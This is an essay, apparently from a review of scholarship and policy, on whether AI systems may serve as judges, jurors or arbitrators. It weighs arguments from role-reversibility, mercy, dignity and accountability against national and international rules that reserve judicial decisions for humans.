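In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that democratic government requires role-reversibility when the judges are human, but denies that it must when they are AIs. Role-reversibility is a formal ideal, meaning it concerns who could occupy which position. He argues that it serves substantive ends, which AI judges might secure in some other way. More generally, he argues that with new technology, a formal ideal and the ends it serves may no longer go together, even if they always have before, so we should examine them separately. He also argues that AI judges' output lacks a proper rationale, so he is not defending them in general.

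Protection against self-serving rulers is one purpose that fits this pattern. A king who is exempt from the law can make it harsh without suffering under it, and can use trials to get rid of his rivals. Making judges live under the law they apply reduces that danger. An AI with no property, family or rivals would have nothing to gain from a harsh law, so the danger might not arise. Football associations forbid referees to bet on their own matches for a similar reason, but they don't need such a rule for the camera that shows whether the ball crossed the line.

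But the camera has owners, and so would the AI. If a ministry or a company could adjust the system, and its leaders could avoid being judged by it, they would be in the king's position, with the AI as their instrument. Courts could deal with this by controlling who may change the system and making those people subject to its verdicts. That would support Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument, because it would achieve the demand's purpose without requiring that the AI itself be able to stand trial.

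Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that using automated systems to avoid the need for human discretion in government can improve relations between citizens. Theories that define freedom and equality by how people stand towards each other object to domination and hierarchy among human beings, and Sparks and Jayaram think automation reduces both. A defendant waiting for another person to decide what to do with him is, for the moment, in that person's power. If a machine applies a public rule, he is subject to the rule, not to an official's mood.

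Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply to both arguments that changing places is valuable in itself, not only as protection from bad rulers. On their account, a thief convicted by a fellow citizen takes part in self-rule, and no safeguard on a machine would reproduce that. But a supporter of automation could argue that self-rule happens in the legislature. If citizens chose the lawmakers who wrote the rule, the trial need only carry out what the citizens decided, and a machine could do that. This argument works when the rule settles the case, but less well when someone has to decide whether to go easy on a person whom the rule condemns.

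### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, published on the same day as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) base their defence on that decision. They describe role-reversibility as a deontic reason to keep some judging human, a reason of duty that would hold even if machines produced better results by every measure. They place it in a history of thinking about criminal justice from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody could automate even in principle.

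Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a lecture in February 2026. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains his distinction between justice, which concerns what people deserve, and mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. Suppose that a woman deserves six months in prison for fraud and the judge lets her go home. If the sentencing rules reduce the penalty for anyone who cares for a young child, and she does, then she is entitled to the reduction, and the judge has given her justice under a more detailed rule. Any instruction that tells a machine when to be lenient seems to have the same effect, since it makes leniency an entitlement rather than a gift.

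This is a good argument against a machine that follows a list of instructions, but it is weaker against a language model, which has learned from examples and can depart from a rule without another rule telling it to. Volokh would be satisfied with merciful decisions, as he is with compassionate ones. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can say that the defendants would still not have received mercy only if they hold that mercy depends on who gives it. That is plausible, because nobody would call it mercy if a clerk spared a defendant a sentence by losing the file. The law school's summary of the lecture says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", not that automating it is impossible, and the wording may be the school's rather than the lecturer's.

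Even if mercy needs a certain kind of giver, it may not need one who could stand trial. Seneca addressed his essay *On Mercy* to the emperor Nero and defined mercy partly as the leniency of a superior towards an inferior. No court could have tried Nero, so he fails the test of role-reversibility just as the king does. But Seneca also reminds him that everyone has done wrong. Perhaps knowing that she has done things she regrets helps a judge to be merciful. People have such regrets in common whether or not they are equal before the law. This would be a reason to want a human judge, though Brennan-Marquez and Henderson had said that the judge's being human was not the point.

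Scholars also dispute whether courts should show mercy at all. *Mercy in Context*, an article in a Texas Law Review symposium, collects the opposing views. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy called mercy a vice that comes from dangerous sentimentality. Dan Markel, a criminal law scholar, argued that mercy to an offender undermines a basic norm of reciprocity. Others think that criminal courts cannot be merciful without contradicting their own purpose. Mercy's defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. Markel's objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, because they too appeal to reciprocity. If two people commit the same fraud and the court spares only one, the other may reasonably object that they were not treated as equal citizens.

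The federal judges in the war crimes experiment responded to a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, but GPT-4o did not. Someone who values mercy might welcome the judges' response, while someone who shares Markel's worry would call it bias, and the experiment cannot show who is right.

### Chatbots in the jury box

*AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), from the University of North Carolina (UNC) School of Law, describes a trial the school staged in October 2025 with three chatbots as the jury. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, presided as judge and set the trial in 2036 under an imaginary AI Criminal Justice Act. He based the facts on a juvenile case in which he had been the defence lawyer.

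The defendant, Henry Justus, was a fictional 17-year-old Black student at a school where one in ten students was Black. Another student had demanded money from a younger white boy, who testified that Justus stood behind him with a menacing stare. The prosecution argued that Justus had helped with a robbery by standing there. Justus said he had not moved towards the boy and had known nothing about the robbery. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and the organisers fed a transcript of what they said to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the trial went on.

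The chatbots then discussed the case over several rounds. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal, and Grok said it was torn. They eventually agreed on not guilty, because the evidence did not prove that Justus shared the other student's intent. Kennedy revealed afterwards that the judge in the real case had convicted quickly and that the state's Court of Appeals had upheld the conviction.

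This comparison is weak evidence about whether AI or human jurors decide better. The real case had a judge and no jury, its facts were not exactly those of the mock trial, and no human jury heard the students' version. The chatbots decided the case only once. They also worked from text, although the case depended on where a large teenager was standing and how he looked at someone. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that followed, noticed that the models gave confidence scores of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. A juror who is 55% sure of guilt should acquit, because that is far from certainty beyond reasonable doubt.

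The trial is more useful as a test of role-reversibility. Eisha Jain, a law professor who called the idea of AI jurors "absolutely dystopian", said that real jurors talk about their own lives, including how they made judgments when they were 15. Every adult juror has been a teenager, and many have probably stood near a friend who was doing something stupid, so they can put themselves in Justus's place as the chatbots cannot. But the judge in the real case had been a teenager too. A judge who can trade places with a defendant may still not sympathise with him, and still needs to notice when the evidence is thin.

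The chatbots acquitted on the ground that the prosecution had failed to prove its case, so the acquittal was not an act of mercy either. Jury nullification comes closer to mercy. It is the power of jurors to acquit someone whom the evidence shows to be guilty, because they think the case should never have come to court. Jain values it as a democratic check on the government, and she doubted that an AI would think of using it or would ask why the matter was a criminal case at all. Researchers could test this by giving models cases in which the law is clear and the prosecution seems unjust. Even if a model did refuse to convict, it would be hard to call the refusal democratic, because the model does not live under the law as jurors and defendants do.

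Kennedy thinks that criminal courts should not use AI jurors, because people want and need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. He wondered, though, whether people might come to see AI as at least as legitimate as a jury after ten years of taking medical and financial advice from it. That would remove the objection about perceived legitimacy, but the claim that people need human jurors would still require a separate defence.

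Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues in a 2026 essay for The Conversation that doubt is part of a juror's task. An AI can report how uncertain it is, but jurors have to consider what kind of uncertainty they feel, and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is too weak. They know they may be about to hurt an innocent person, and they imagine being in the defendant's place. She cites the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the standard of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that in judging others they were doing what only God should do. On Whitman's account, the rule that jurors must be unanimous gave them some moral comfort because twelve people shared the responsibility.

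Part of Chakravarti's argument concerns decision quality. If anxious jurors examine the evidence more closely, a machine that examines it just as closely without anxiety will do as well. The rest concerns what a conviction is. She says that jurors who convict show they are willing to be accountable for a punishment, and that a community that punishes people ought to include some who have accepted that burden. An AI could recommend the same sentence without anyone accepting that burden. This would be a reason to keep human jurors even if their doubts never changed a verdict.

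### A duty that people owe each other

Two 2026 articles in *Philosophy of AI* approach judging through dignity. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people have a duty to make certain decisions about one another, and that they fail in this duty when they hand those decisions to a machine, even if it reaches the same conclusion a human expert would have.

Susienka's argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are owed as moral agents, whatever they have achieved. She thinks this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of a decision to send someone to prison for life. Someone has to endorse this sentence for this defendant, knowing what it will do to his life. She thinks something is lost without such a person even if a machine decides everything correctly, whereas much of the literature on AI and responsibility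 is about whom to blame for a machine's mistakes.

She considers the reply that a court which sends everyone before the same unbiased machine treats them all as equals. She answers that it would treat them all the same, but none of them would have a judge who recognised them as an equal in a vulnerable position. She also complains that AI judges people by statistics, such as their postcode or what their parents did, when each person deserves a judgment about their own case. This complaint applies to a program that calculates the risk of reoffending from a few facts. It is less convincing when applied to a language model that has read the whole file. A human judge who follows a sentencing guideline also relies on generalisations.

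Susienka denies that present AI can bear moral weight, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and a share in human vulnerability. A more advanced machine might one day meet these conditions, but she adds that even then we should ask whether to pass the duty to an agent that does not have the obligations people have to each other. Similarly, if a friend apologizes for you, the person you hurt may still want an apology from you, even if your friend finds better words and feels sorrier than you do.

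The comparison also raises a difficulty, because most citizens have already passed the duty to judge to professional judges, and they could not pass on an apology in this way. Susienka can reply that a judge is one of us and acts within a relationship to the defendant that the judge's office creates. But a society that appointed AI judges would also be creating an office with duties to defendants. To explain why that office would not count, Susienka has to return either to what the AI lacks or to its not being one of us.

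If recognition is owed to the defendant, it seems that he could decline it. An innocent man who knew that the AI court made fewer mistakes might give up recognition for a better chance of acquittal. Susienka's partial answer is that outsourcing also harms those who do it. Citizens who stop making hard decisions lose the ability to make them and the sense that their society is their responsibility. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a person in front of her also has an occasion to ask whether the law is right. The defendant can't waive these losses on everyone's behalf. But the losses build up over thousands of cases, and it is hard to see why one defendant should bear a higher risk of wrongful conviction to prevent them.

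Susienka's view allows AI to serve as an adviser if a person really takes up its recommendation. She doubts this would happen often, since judges would be under pressure to agree with the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that people in that position may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame. A judge who signs drafts unread would not bear the weight of the decision at all. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should choose those cases through open debate. Some official statements already assert a right to a human judge.

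Whitman thinks unanimity helped jurors because it spread a heavy responsibility among twelve people. This is in tension with Susienka's claim that recognition fails when responsibility is so diffuse that nobody acknowledges carrying it. The two views are compatible for a jury if each juror knows that a single vote to acquit would have prevented the conviction. It would be harder to say the same of a court system in which programmers, officials and a supervising judge each contributed a little to the sentence.

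Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, doubt that the effects of AI should be understood as effects on human dignity. They argue that every person has intrinsic dignity, which no technology can reduce, but that AI can reduce social dignity, the standing that comes with a role. Judges have this standing partly because they give reasons for their decisions, so a judge who relied on an opaque system might lose some of it. Their view conflicts with Susienka's less than it seems to, because they accept that people can fail to honour a dignity they cannot destroy, and she is describing such a failure. But the standing of judges gives a defendant little reason to want a human judge, and Tamez and Symons even allow that it might be good if some social roles lost part of their dignity.

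### Who answers when the model has gone

A human judge who convicts someone in March will usually still exist when the appeal is heard in September, but the company that supplied an AI judge may have retrained or replaced it by then. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calls this the versioning problem and argues that it rules out giving AI judicial authority. The preprint holds that when a court does irreversible harm, such as by imprisoning someone, the law requires a mind that can answer for that harm, because an obligation between two parties requires the one who owes it to continue to exist.

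The preprint supports this with an example from medieval English law. A landowner could transfer his land to a feoffee to uses, who held it for someone else's benefit, rather like a modern trustee. If the feoffee kept the profits, the Court of Chancery could order him to hand them over. According to the preprint, the court did this because his conscience was bound, not because he held an office.

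The feoffee is a poor comparison for a judge. If a judge dies or retires while an appeal is pending, the appeal goes ahead. The higher court examines the record and the written reasons, usually without calling the trial judge to explain them. If it orders a new hearing, another judge can take it. In the United States, a defendant generally cannot sue a judge for damages over a ruling, even a bad one. The system's continuity comes largely from the office, which an AI could hold through any number of versions.

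Engineers could also solve the practical problem more completely for an AI than for a human judge. They could store the exact model that decided the case, and the appeal court could run it again with the same evidence, whereas no one can return a human judge to her state of mind at the trial.

A stored model might still not be answerable in the sense that the preprint intends. Judges answer for some things personally. A judge who took a bribe can go to prison, and one who comes to believe that she convicted an innocent man may feel bound to say so, even years after the case has closed. A model can't reconsider its verdicts while it is stored on a disk. If it turned out to have convicted innocent people, the officials who chose it could apologise and pay compensation, but they would be answering for choosing it, since none of them had decided the cases.

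## Laws and official statements that reserve judging for humans

Estonia never built a robot judge, although it is known worldwide for having done so. In March 2019, the magazine Wired reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design one for a backlog of small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the system would analyse the documents in disputes over less than €7,000 and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge.

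In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called Wired's 2019 article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had a project "or even an ambition" to develop an AI judge. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment procedure, in which a creditor asks a court to order payment of an undisputed debt. These orders make up around half of all Estonian civil cases. Software already generates and sends the documents, which nobody has to sign, and the ministry thought the procedure could become autonomous.

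The denial and the plan are consistent if issuing an uncontested payment order is not judging. That view seems reasonable, since the parties have no disagreement to settle. But some debtors stay silent because they did not understand the letter, and the order binds them as firmly as if a judge had heard them. A rule that only humans may judge therefore has to specify which acts of a court count as judging, and that definition may determine whether a person or a machine handles half of a country's civil cases.

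Estonian law reserves judicial decisions for human judges. Ellex's *Robot judge*, a law firm's summary of an article by Karl Joonas Kendla, describes this rule as a "monopoly of justice" that also guards against outside influence. Kendla argues that an AI with the power to decide would need strict safeguards for judicial independence and impartiality. This suggests that he worries more about who might control the AI than about what kind of thing it is.

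### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is firmer about AI judges in its preamble than in its binding rules. *Recital 61* (2024) states that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own.

The binding part of the Act (European Union, 2024) classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to particular facts. High-risk systems are legal, but their suppliers and users must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Judging cases is not among the uses of AI that the Act bans.

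The high-risk duties do not yet apply to courts. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for the uses listed in the Act, including those in courts, is 2 December 2027.

In the same recital, lawmakers justified the high-risk classification by the risk of bias, error and opacity. They gave no separate reason for keeping the final decision human, though they may also have thought that people have a right to a human judge. Bias and error are not reasons to exclude an AI if we assume it decides as well as a human and, as discussed earlier, the concern about opacity would not apply to an AI that people could inspect and challenge.

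Heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports that Germany's justice ministry reads the country's constitution as reserving judicial power for judges. On this reading, a human must make the final decision in a dispute and answer for it personally. Better software would not weaken this argument, because the argument depends on having someone to answer for the decision.

The Act also requires officials to decide when help with a judgment becomes part of making it. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk, even for small claims and uncontested payment orders, because drafting a judgment is so close to deciding the case. Proofreading software is exempt. So is a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft seems to have missed, as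 long as it does not suggest the answers. An AI that reads the file before the judge has decided can influence the outcome far more easily than one that reads it afterwards.

### A right to a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. She bases this on article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that guarantees a fair hearing but does not mention machines. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose reports to the UN do not bind governments.

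*Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues similarly that article 14, like article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, already implicitly requires a human judge, and that states should make the requirement explicit. The people who drafted these treaties had no reason to consider machine judges, so their silence is weak evidence for either side, and the argument has to rest on the purpose of a fair hearing.

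The judges Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions, but for different reasons. Some thought that cases such as those in family courts need sensitivity and human understanding. Others thought that a criminal defendant's dignity requires a human to determine guilt, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision.

The dignity argument clearly still applies if AI decides as well as a human judge, and Susienka's account of recognition is one attempt to explain it. The argument from human understanding still applies only if a parent in a custody case is owed a judge who understands her, whether or not that changes the ruling. The claim that AI cannot reason is close to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, and depends on whether a model's written argument can be the basis of its decision.

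Satterthwaite also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which ruled on judges' use of AI in 2025. The court held that the legitimacy of justice comes from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened", understood and acted with conscience. Taken literally, this makes legitimacy depend on what people believe, and they could still believe a human had listened when the judge had signed a machine's draft without reading it. Most people would think the litigant had still lost something, so they must care whether a person really listened.

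Satterthwaite's position leaves little room for trade-offs. The committee that oversees the treaty describes the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as absolute, so governments may make no exceptions to it. If that right includes a human judge, no gain in accuracy or speed could justify doing without one.

But the treaty also gives people a right to a hearing without unreasonable delay. Satterthwaite reports that more than 80 million cases were awaiting judgment in Brazil, where many people think faster decisions are worth the risks of using AI. She accepts that some uses of AI may be worth their risks, but only to help human judges. The difficult case is a claimant who would have to wait six years for a human judge but could get an equally good AI decision next week. If she prefers the AI, she might ask whose right the government is protecting by making her wait.

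Satterthwaite argues that the size of a claim should not determine whether a human judges it. Someone who depends heavily on the money at stake in a "small" claim, she says, should not have to give up human adjudication. Her argument counts against compulsory AI courts for minor disputes, like the one in the Estonian story. It has less force against an AI court that the claimant may choose, provided that a human judge is a real alternative and the other party also agrees.

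### The Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT

After a judge in Colombia used a chatbot, the country's constitutional court considered who had decided the case. A mother living in extreme poverty had asked a health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's treatment and to pay for his transport to therapy. A lower court ruled for her, and a second judge upheld the ruling on appeal in January 2023. He had asked ChatGPT questions about the case and copied its answers into his judgment.

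In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling because it was unsure whether a judge of the Republic or ChatGPT had made the decision. It also asked whether the reasons given were proper or came from the software's bias and inventions. These concerns are separate, because a decision made by ChatGPT would have been invalid even if every sentence in it were true.

The court found that the judge had decided the case himself. His judgment introduced the questions to ChatGPT only after stating a position, identifying the constitutional rules and a relevant precedent, and concluding that the fees kept the child from getting treatment. The court therefore held that the software had not taken over the judge's function and that he had not violated the right to due process, but it found that he had fallen short on transparency and responsibility.

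This reasoning relies on the order of the written judgment, which may differ from the order in which the judge thought. A judge could ask a chatbot for the answer first and still mention it last in the judgment. The test still makes sense if courts can apply it honestly, and it resembles the European Commission's exemption for software that checks a draft the judge has already written.

The Corte Constitucional adopted twelve principles for future cases, one of which is that AI must not substitute for human rationality. It specified that judges may not hand over to AI the interpretation of facts and evidence, giving reasons for a decision, or making the decision. This forbids more than the European recital does, because a judge who decided every case himself would still break the rule if he let a machine supply his reasons.

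The court was partly concerned with decision quality, specifically invented facts and discriminatory bias. It also relied on judicial independence and on the guarantee of a "natural judge", which entitles people to a judge whom the law has designated in advance. An accurate AI would still not satisfy that guarantee, but only because nobody has appointed it. If Colombia amended its constitution to create AI judges, it would need another reason to consider them improper.

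### Answering for the decision

China's Supreme People's Court says in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI may not make a judicial decision in place of a judge in any case, "disregarding technology advancement". The ban therefore applies even if AI decides as well as a judge. AI output is for reference only, and judges may refuse to use it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* describes the document as guidance and notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. The court has not softened its position since, and Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (March 2026) reported on the limit again.

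The Supreme People's Court says the ban exists because only judicial bodies may exercise judicial power and the person who makes a decision must answer for it. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India similarly barred district judges from using AI to reach findings or decide on orders, on the grounds that responsibility for a judgment lies wholly with the judge.

Even if an AI decides cases as well as a human judge, accountability is still some reason to prefer the human. An AI that gets 970 of 1,000 cases right still gets 30 wrong, and the people who lose those cases will want someone to answer for it. The officials who chose the AI could answer for choosing it. A supporter of the Chinese rule who wants to exclude AI judges altogether has to argue that this is not enough, and that whoever punishes someone or takes their property must answer for that act.

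The Chinese rule gives human judges the sole right to decide cases, but it does not ensure that they decide independently. The same document encourages courts to use AI throughout a case, from reviewing evidence to drafting documents, and to develop software that warns when a judge's decision departs from the usual standard. Satterthwaite reports that AI tools in Chinese courts monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform to what the software suggests.

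Independence would matter even if an AI judge decided well, because its owner could later alter it. But a lack of independence is not an objection to the judge being an AI, since a human judge whom a minister could dismiss for an unwelcome ruling would have the same defect.

### Sumption and Vos

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks that AI should never replace human judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article he wrote for The Daily Telegraph in June 2026. He welcomes AI for managing large amounts of material, for example in complex fraud trials. But he says it cannot empathise with people, "with their aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic.

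Sumption also predicts that people will accept a decision against them less readily from a machine than from a human. That may well be true now, but it cannot justify the word "never", because people could get used to AI judges. His point about empathy could justify it, if litigants are owed a judge who can feel for them and no machine will ever be able to.

He concludes that a judge's work "can never be impersonal". This is convincing for a judge deciding whether a mother may keep her children, but much less so for one ordering payment of an undisputed phone bill, where we would be surprised to learn that the judge had any emotional response.

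Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, told the Law Society of Scotland in June 2023 that AI might at some stage take some decisions, at first very minor ones. He wanted the parties to know whether a judge or a machine had decided, and always to be able to appeal to a human judge. He thought people were unlikely ever to accept machine decisions on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children, but might come to trust them in commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expect.

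Both men appeal to public confidence, and they differ mainly over how far it would extend to AI decisions. If confidence is what matters, courts can test it by offering AI decisions in a few kinds of dispute and seeing whether people choose them. That kind of test cannot settle Sumption's claim about empathy or Satterthwaite's claim about a right to a human judge, which would not disappear just because most litigants had stopped caring about it.

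Someone who cares about standing could also treat the need for a human judge as a matter of degree. Sending a man to prison condemns him on behalf of the community, while dividing the cost of a damaged fence between two neighbours condemns neither of them. Dignity might therefore require a human judge in the criminal court but allow a machine to settle the fence dispute. However, the treaty right on which Satterthwaite relies covers civil disputes as well as criminal charges, so it gives her no obvious basis for that distinction.

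An appeal to a human judge, which Vos proposed and the Estonian story also included, would let litigants take their case to a person, while most cases would still end with the AI's ruling. But the appeal judge would normally start from that ruling and ask whether it was wrong, and litigants who could not afford to appeal would never get a human decision. Someone who thinks that people are owed a human decision should want the appeal to be free and to start the case afresh.

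### Judges who approve a machine's draft

The rules discussed so far all allow AI to assist a human judge, but they differ on how much. Benedikt Schmitz, a law lecturer at the University of Groningen, expressed the usual view in an interview titled *AI must not take the place of the judge* (van der Meer, 2026), saying that AI could save time but must not replace the judge. This view leaves open how much of a judge's work AI can do before it has replaced the judge.

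Some courts have made considerable progress towards automatic drafting. The local court in Frankfurt, which receives thousands of claims from airline passengers each year, tested a system called Frauke that extracts the details of a claim and proposes passages from earlier judgments. In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced a tool to draft judgments in cases such as drink-driving. The same year, the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced a system that covers every stage from filing to drafting. According to China Daily (2025), it cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes.

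If the judge has already read the file and decided, the draft mostly saves typing. If she has not, five minutes is enough to skim the draft but not to check it against the evidence. Satterthwaite calls verification a myth for a related reason. A judge can be sure the draft is right only by repeating all of the machine's work, which saves no time. Even a summary can influence the result, because the judge may never learn of a fact it omits.

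Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, concludes that providing the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires for AI systems used in court is too big a task for judges alone. One reason to agree is that a judge sees the software's errors one case at a time. If the software slightly undervalued the testimony of people who speak through an interpreter, each draft ruling might look reasonable, and only someone who compared hundreds of them would notice.

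Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 decisions for a judge, and 30 are wrong. If she studies every case and catches 20 of the errors, she approves 98% of the drafts. A colleague who signs everything unread approves 100% without judging any of the cases. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is not doing her job, because even a careful judge would approve most of a good AI's drafts.

Court managers could tell the two judges apart by adding some drafts with deliberate mistakes, as airports test their staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The careful judge would stop most of these drafts, while the other would sign them all. The managers would have to withdraw the drafts before anyone received one.

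Human review becomes harder to justify by its results as the AI improves. Under the equal-quality assumption, a judge who overrules the AI may be wrong as often as she is right. She can still improve on its decisions if she and the AI make different kinds of mistakes and she knows when to trust her own judgment. Otherwise, her review changes nothing or makes the decisions worse. Volokh would let the AI decide alone at that point. A court that still requires a judge's review needs a reason other than the quality of the decisions.

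Whether the judge's signature is enough depends on why judging is reserved for humans. Her signature satisfies the guarantee of a natural judge, because the law appointed her, and it provides someone to hold responsible. It doesn't give litigants the understanding or recognition they are owed unless she has considered the case herself. Whether it satisfies role-reversibility is less clear. She could stand trial, so she passes the test as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson word it, but it is hard to call it self-rule when a fellow citizen relays a decision that she never made.

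In many courts, judges also sign judgments that clerks or junior lawyers have drafted, and few litigants think that this deprives them of a judge. In Universidad Externado's *Análisis de la sentencia T-323* (2025), notes from a Colombian law school's discussion of the ChatGPT case, one speaker observed that human judges have biases too and sometimes sign a text they have not seen. He thought that signing such a text was the same as taking one from ChatGPT.

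The comparison is fair if litigants are owed the judge's own attention, since they do not get it in either case. It is less fair if they are owed a human decision, because a clerk is at least a person who read the file. On that view, though, the clerk judged the case without being appointed to do so.

A later Colombian case shows that the timing of a draft judgment can matter more than its author. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, lawyers for a man on trial for sexual offences against a child found a draft judgment in the court's digital file before the hearings had ended. The draft assessed the evidence, sentenced him to 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and upheld his rights to due process and an impartial trial. He would have had good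 reason to complain even if a clerk had written the draft, because it convicted him before his lawyers had finished defending him.

Courts could address the problem of timing by requiring judges to record the outcome and their main reasons before any software produces a draft. The record would show that the judge decided first and that the software only helped her write up the decision, which would fit the Constitutional Court's reasoning about the judge who used ChatGPT. Under such a rule, Shenzhen's courts might still save much of the hour they now save on each document. But judges would still have to read the file and hear the parties, which is the work that courts in a country with 80 million cases waiting would most like to hand over.

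## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to the courts, which can bind people who never agreed to appear before them. The parties to a dispute, or to a contract that might lead to one, choose an arbitrator to settle it and agree to accept the decision, called an award. If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award, and the court will normally do so without asking whether the arbitrator got the facts or the law right. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so she may be a retired judge or an engineer who has never practised law.

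The parties to an arbitration have given the kind of consent that, as Estlund points out, most people never gave their government. Arbitration is therefore a good test of whether people can waive the demand for a human judge. If two informed parties may accept an AI's decision, having a human judge looks like a right that each of them can give up. Otherwise, adjudication itself requires a human decision-maker.

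### From submissions to award

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. Its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the system to two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. For example, the parties might disagree about who must pay under their contract for a late delivery of steel. Both parties must opt in; otherwise, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

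*All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), a report for The Verge, describes how a case proceeds. Each side uploads its position and its documents. The system, which runs on OpenAI's models, summarises them, lists the claims and counterclaims, builds a timeline and picks out the main issues, such as whether there was a valid contract. The parties then say what it has got wrong or left out. A human arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, and approves or edits each issue. The system analyses the issues, the arbitrator comments on its analysis, and the system drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator can change any part of the draft, which becomes an award only when she signs it.

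The Association's own account, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, is simpler and mentions no review by the human arbitrator until the draft exists. It also says that the parties do not see the draft, so they cannot tell how much of it she changed. The Association maintains that the award is hers and that she is responsible for correcting the AI's mistakes. But according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the Association had not published firm guidance on how closely she must review the submissions.

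Feiner reports that the Association expects these cases to take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, and to cost at least 35% less. That would shorten a case by 40% to 50%, about twice the 20% to 25% reduction that the Association says it found in early testing. Neither figure is based on much real use. In February 2026 Bridget McCormack, then the Association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that the system had one case.

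The Association also told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI's decision as with another human arbitrator's. If that is right, it gives some support to the equal-quality assumption for simple construction disputes, although two arbitrators can agree and both be wrong.

Parties who use this system still have a human decision-maker, because a person signs every award, but they give up an arbitrator who works through the file before seeing a machine's account of what matters in it. Arbitrus, a private rival, may require them to give up more. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus AI the First True AI Judge* (2025) reports that Arbitrus promises decisions within 72 hours and would cut the cost of an arbitration from an average of $100,000 to $10,000. An agreement to accept a machine's decision that no person has approved would properly test whether parties can waive having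 a human decide their case.

### Who may be an arbitrator

Some legislatures have already limited whom the parties can agree to appoint. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure, which governs domestic arbitration, allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to act as an arbitrator. Scotland's Arbitration Act of 2010 likewise requires an individual, and the parties cannot contract out of that rule. The drafters were probably thinking of companies, since the French article adds that a legal person named as arbitrator may only organise the arbitration. The aim seems to be that an identifiable human being decides, which would also exclude an AI. However, a human arbitrator who signs an AI's draft would satisfy the wording.

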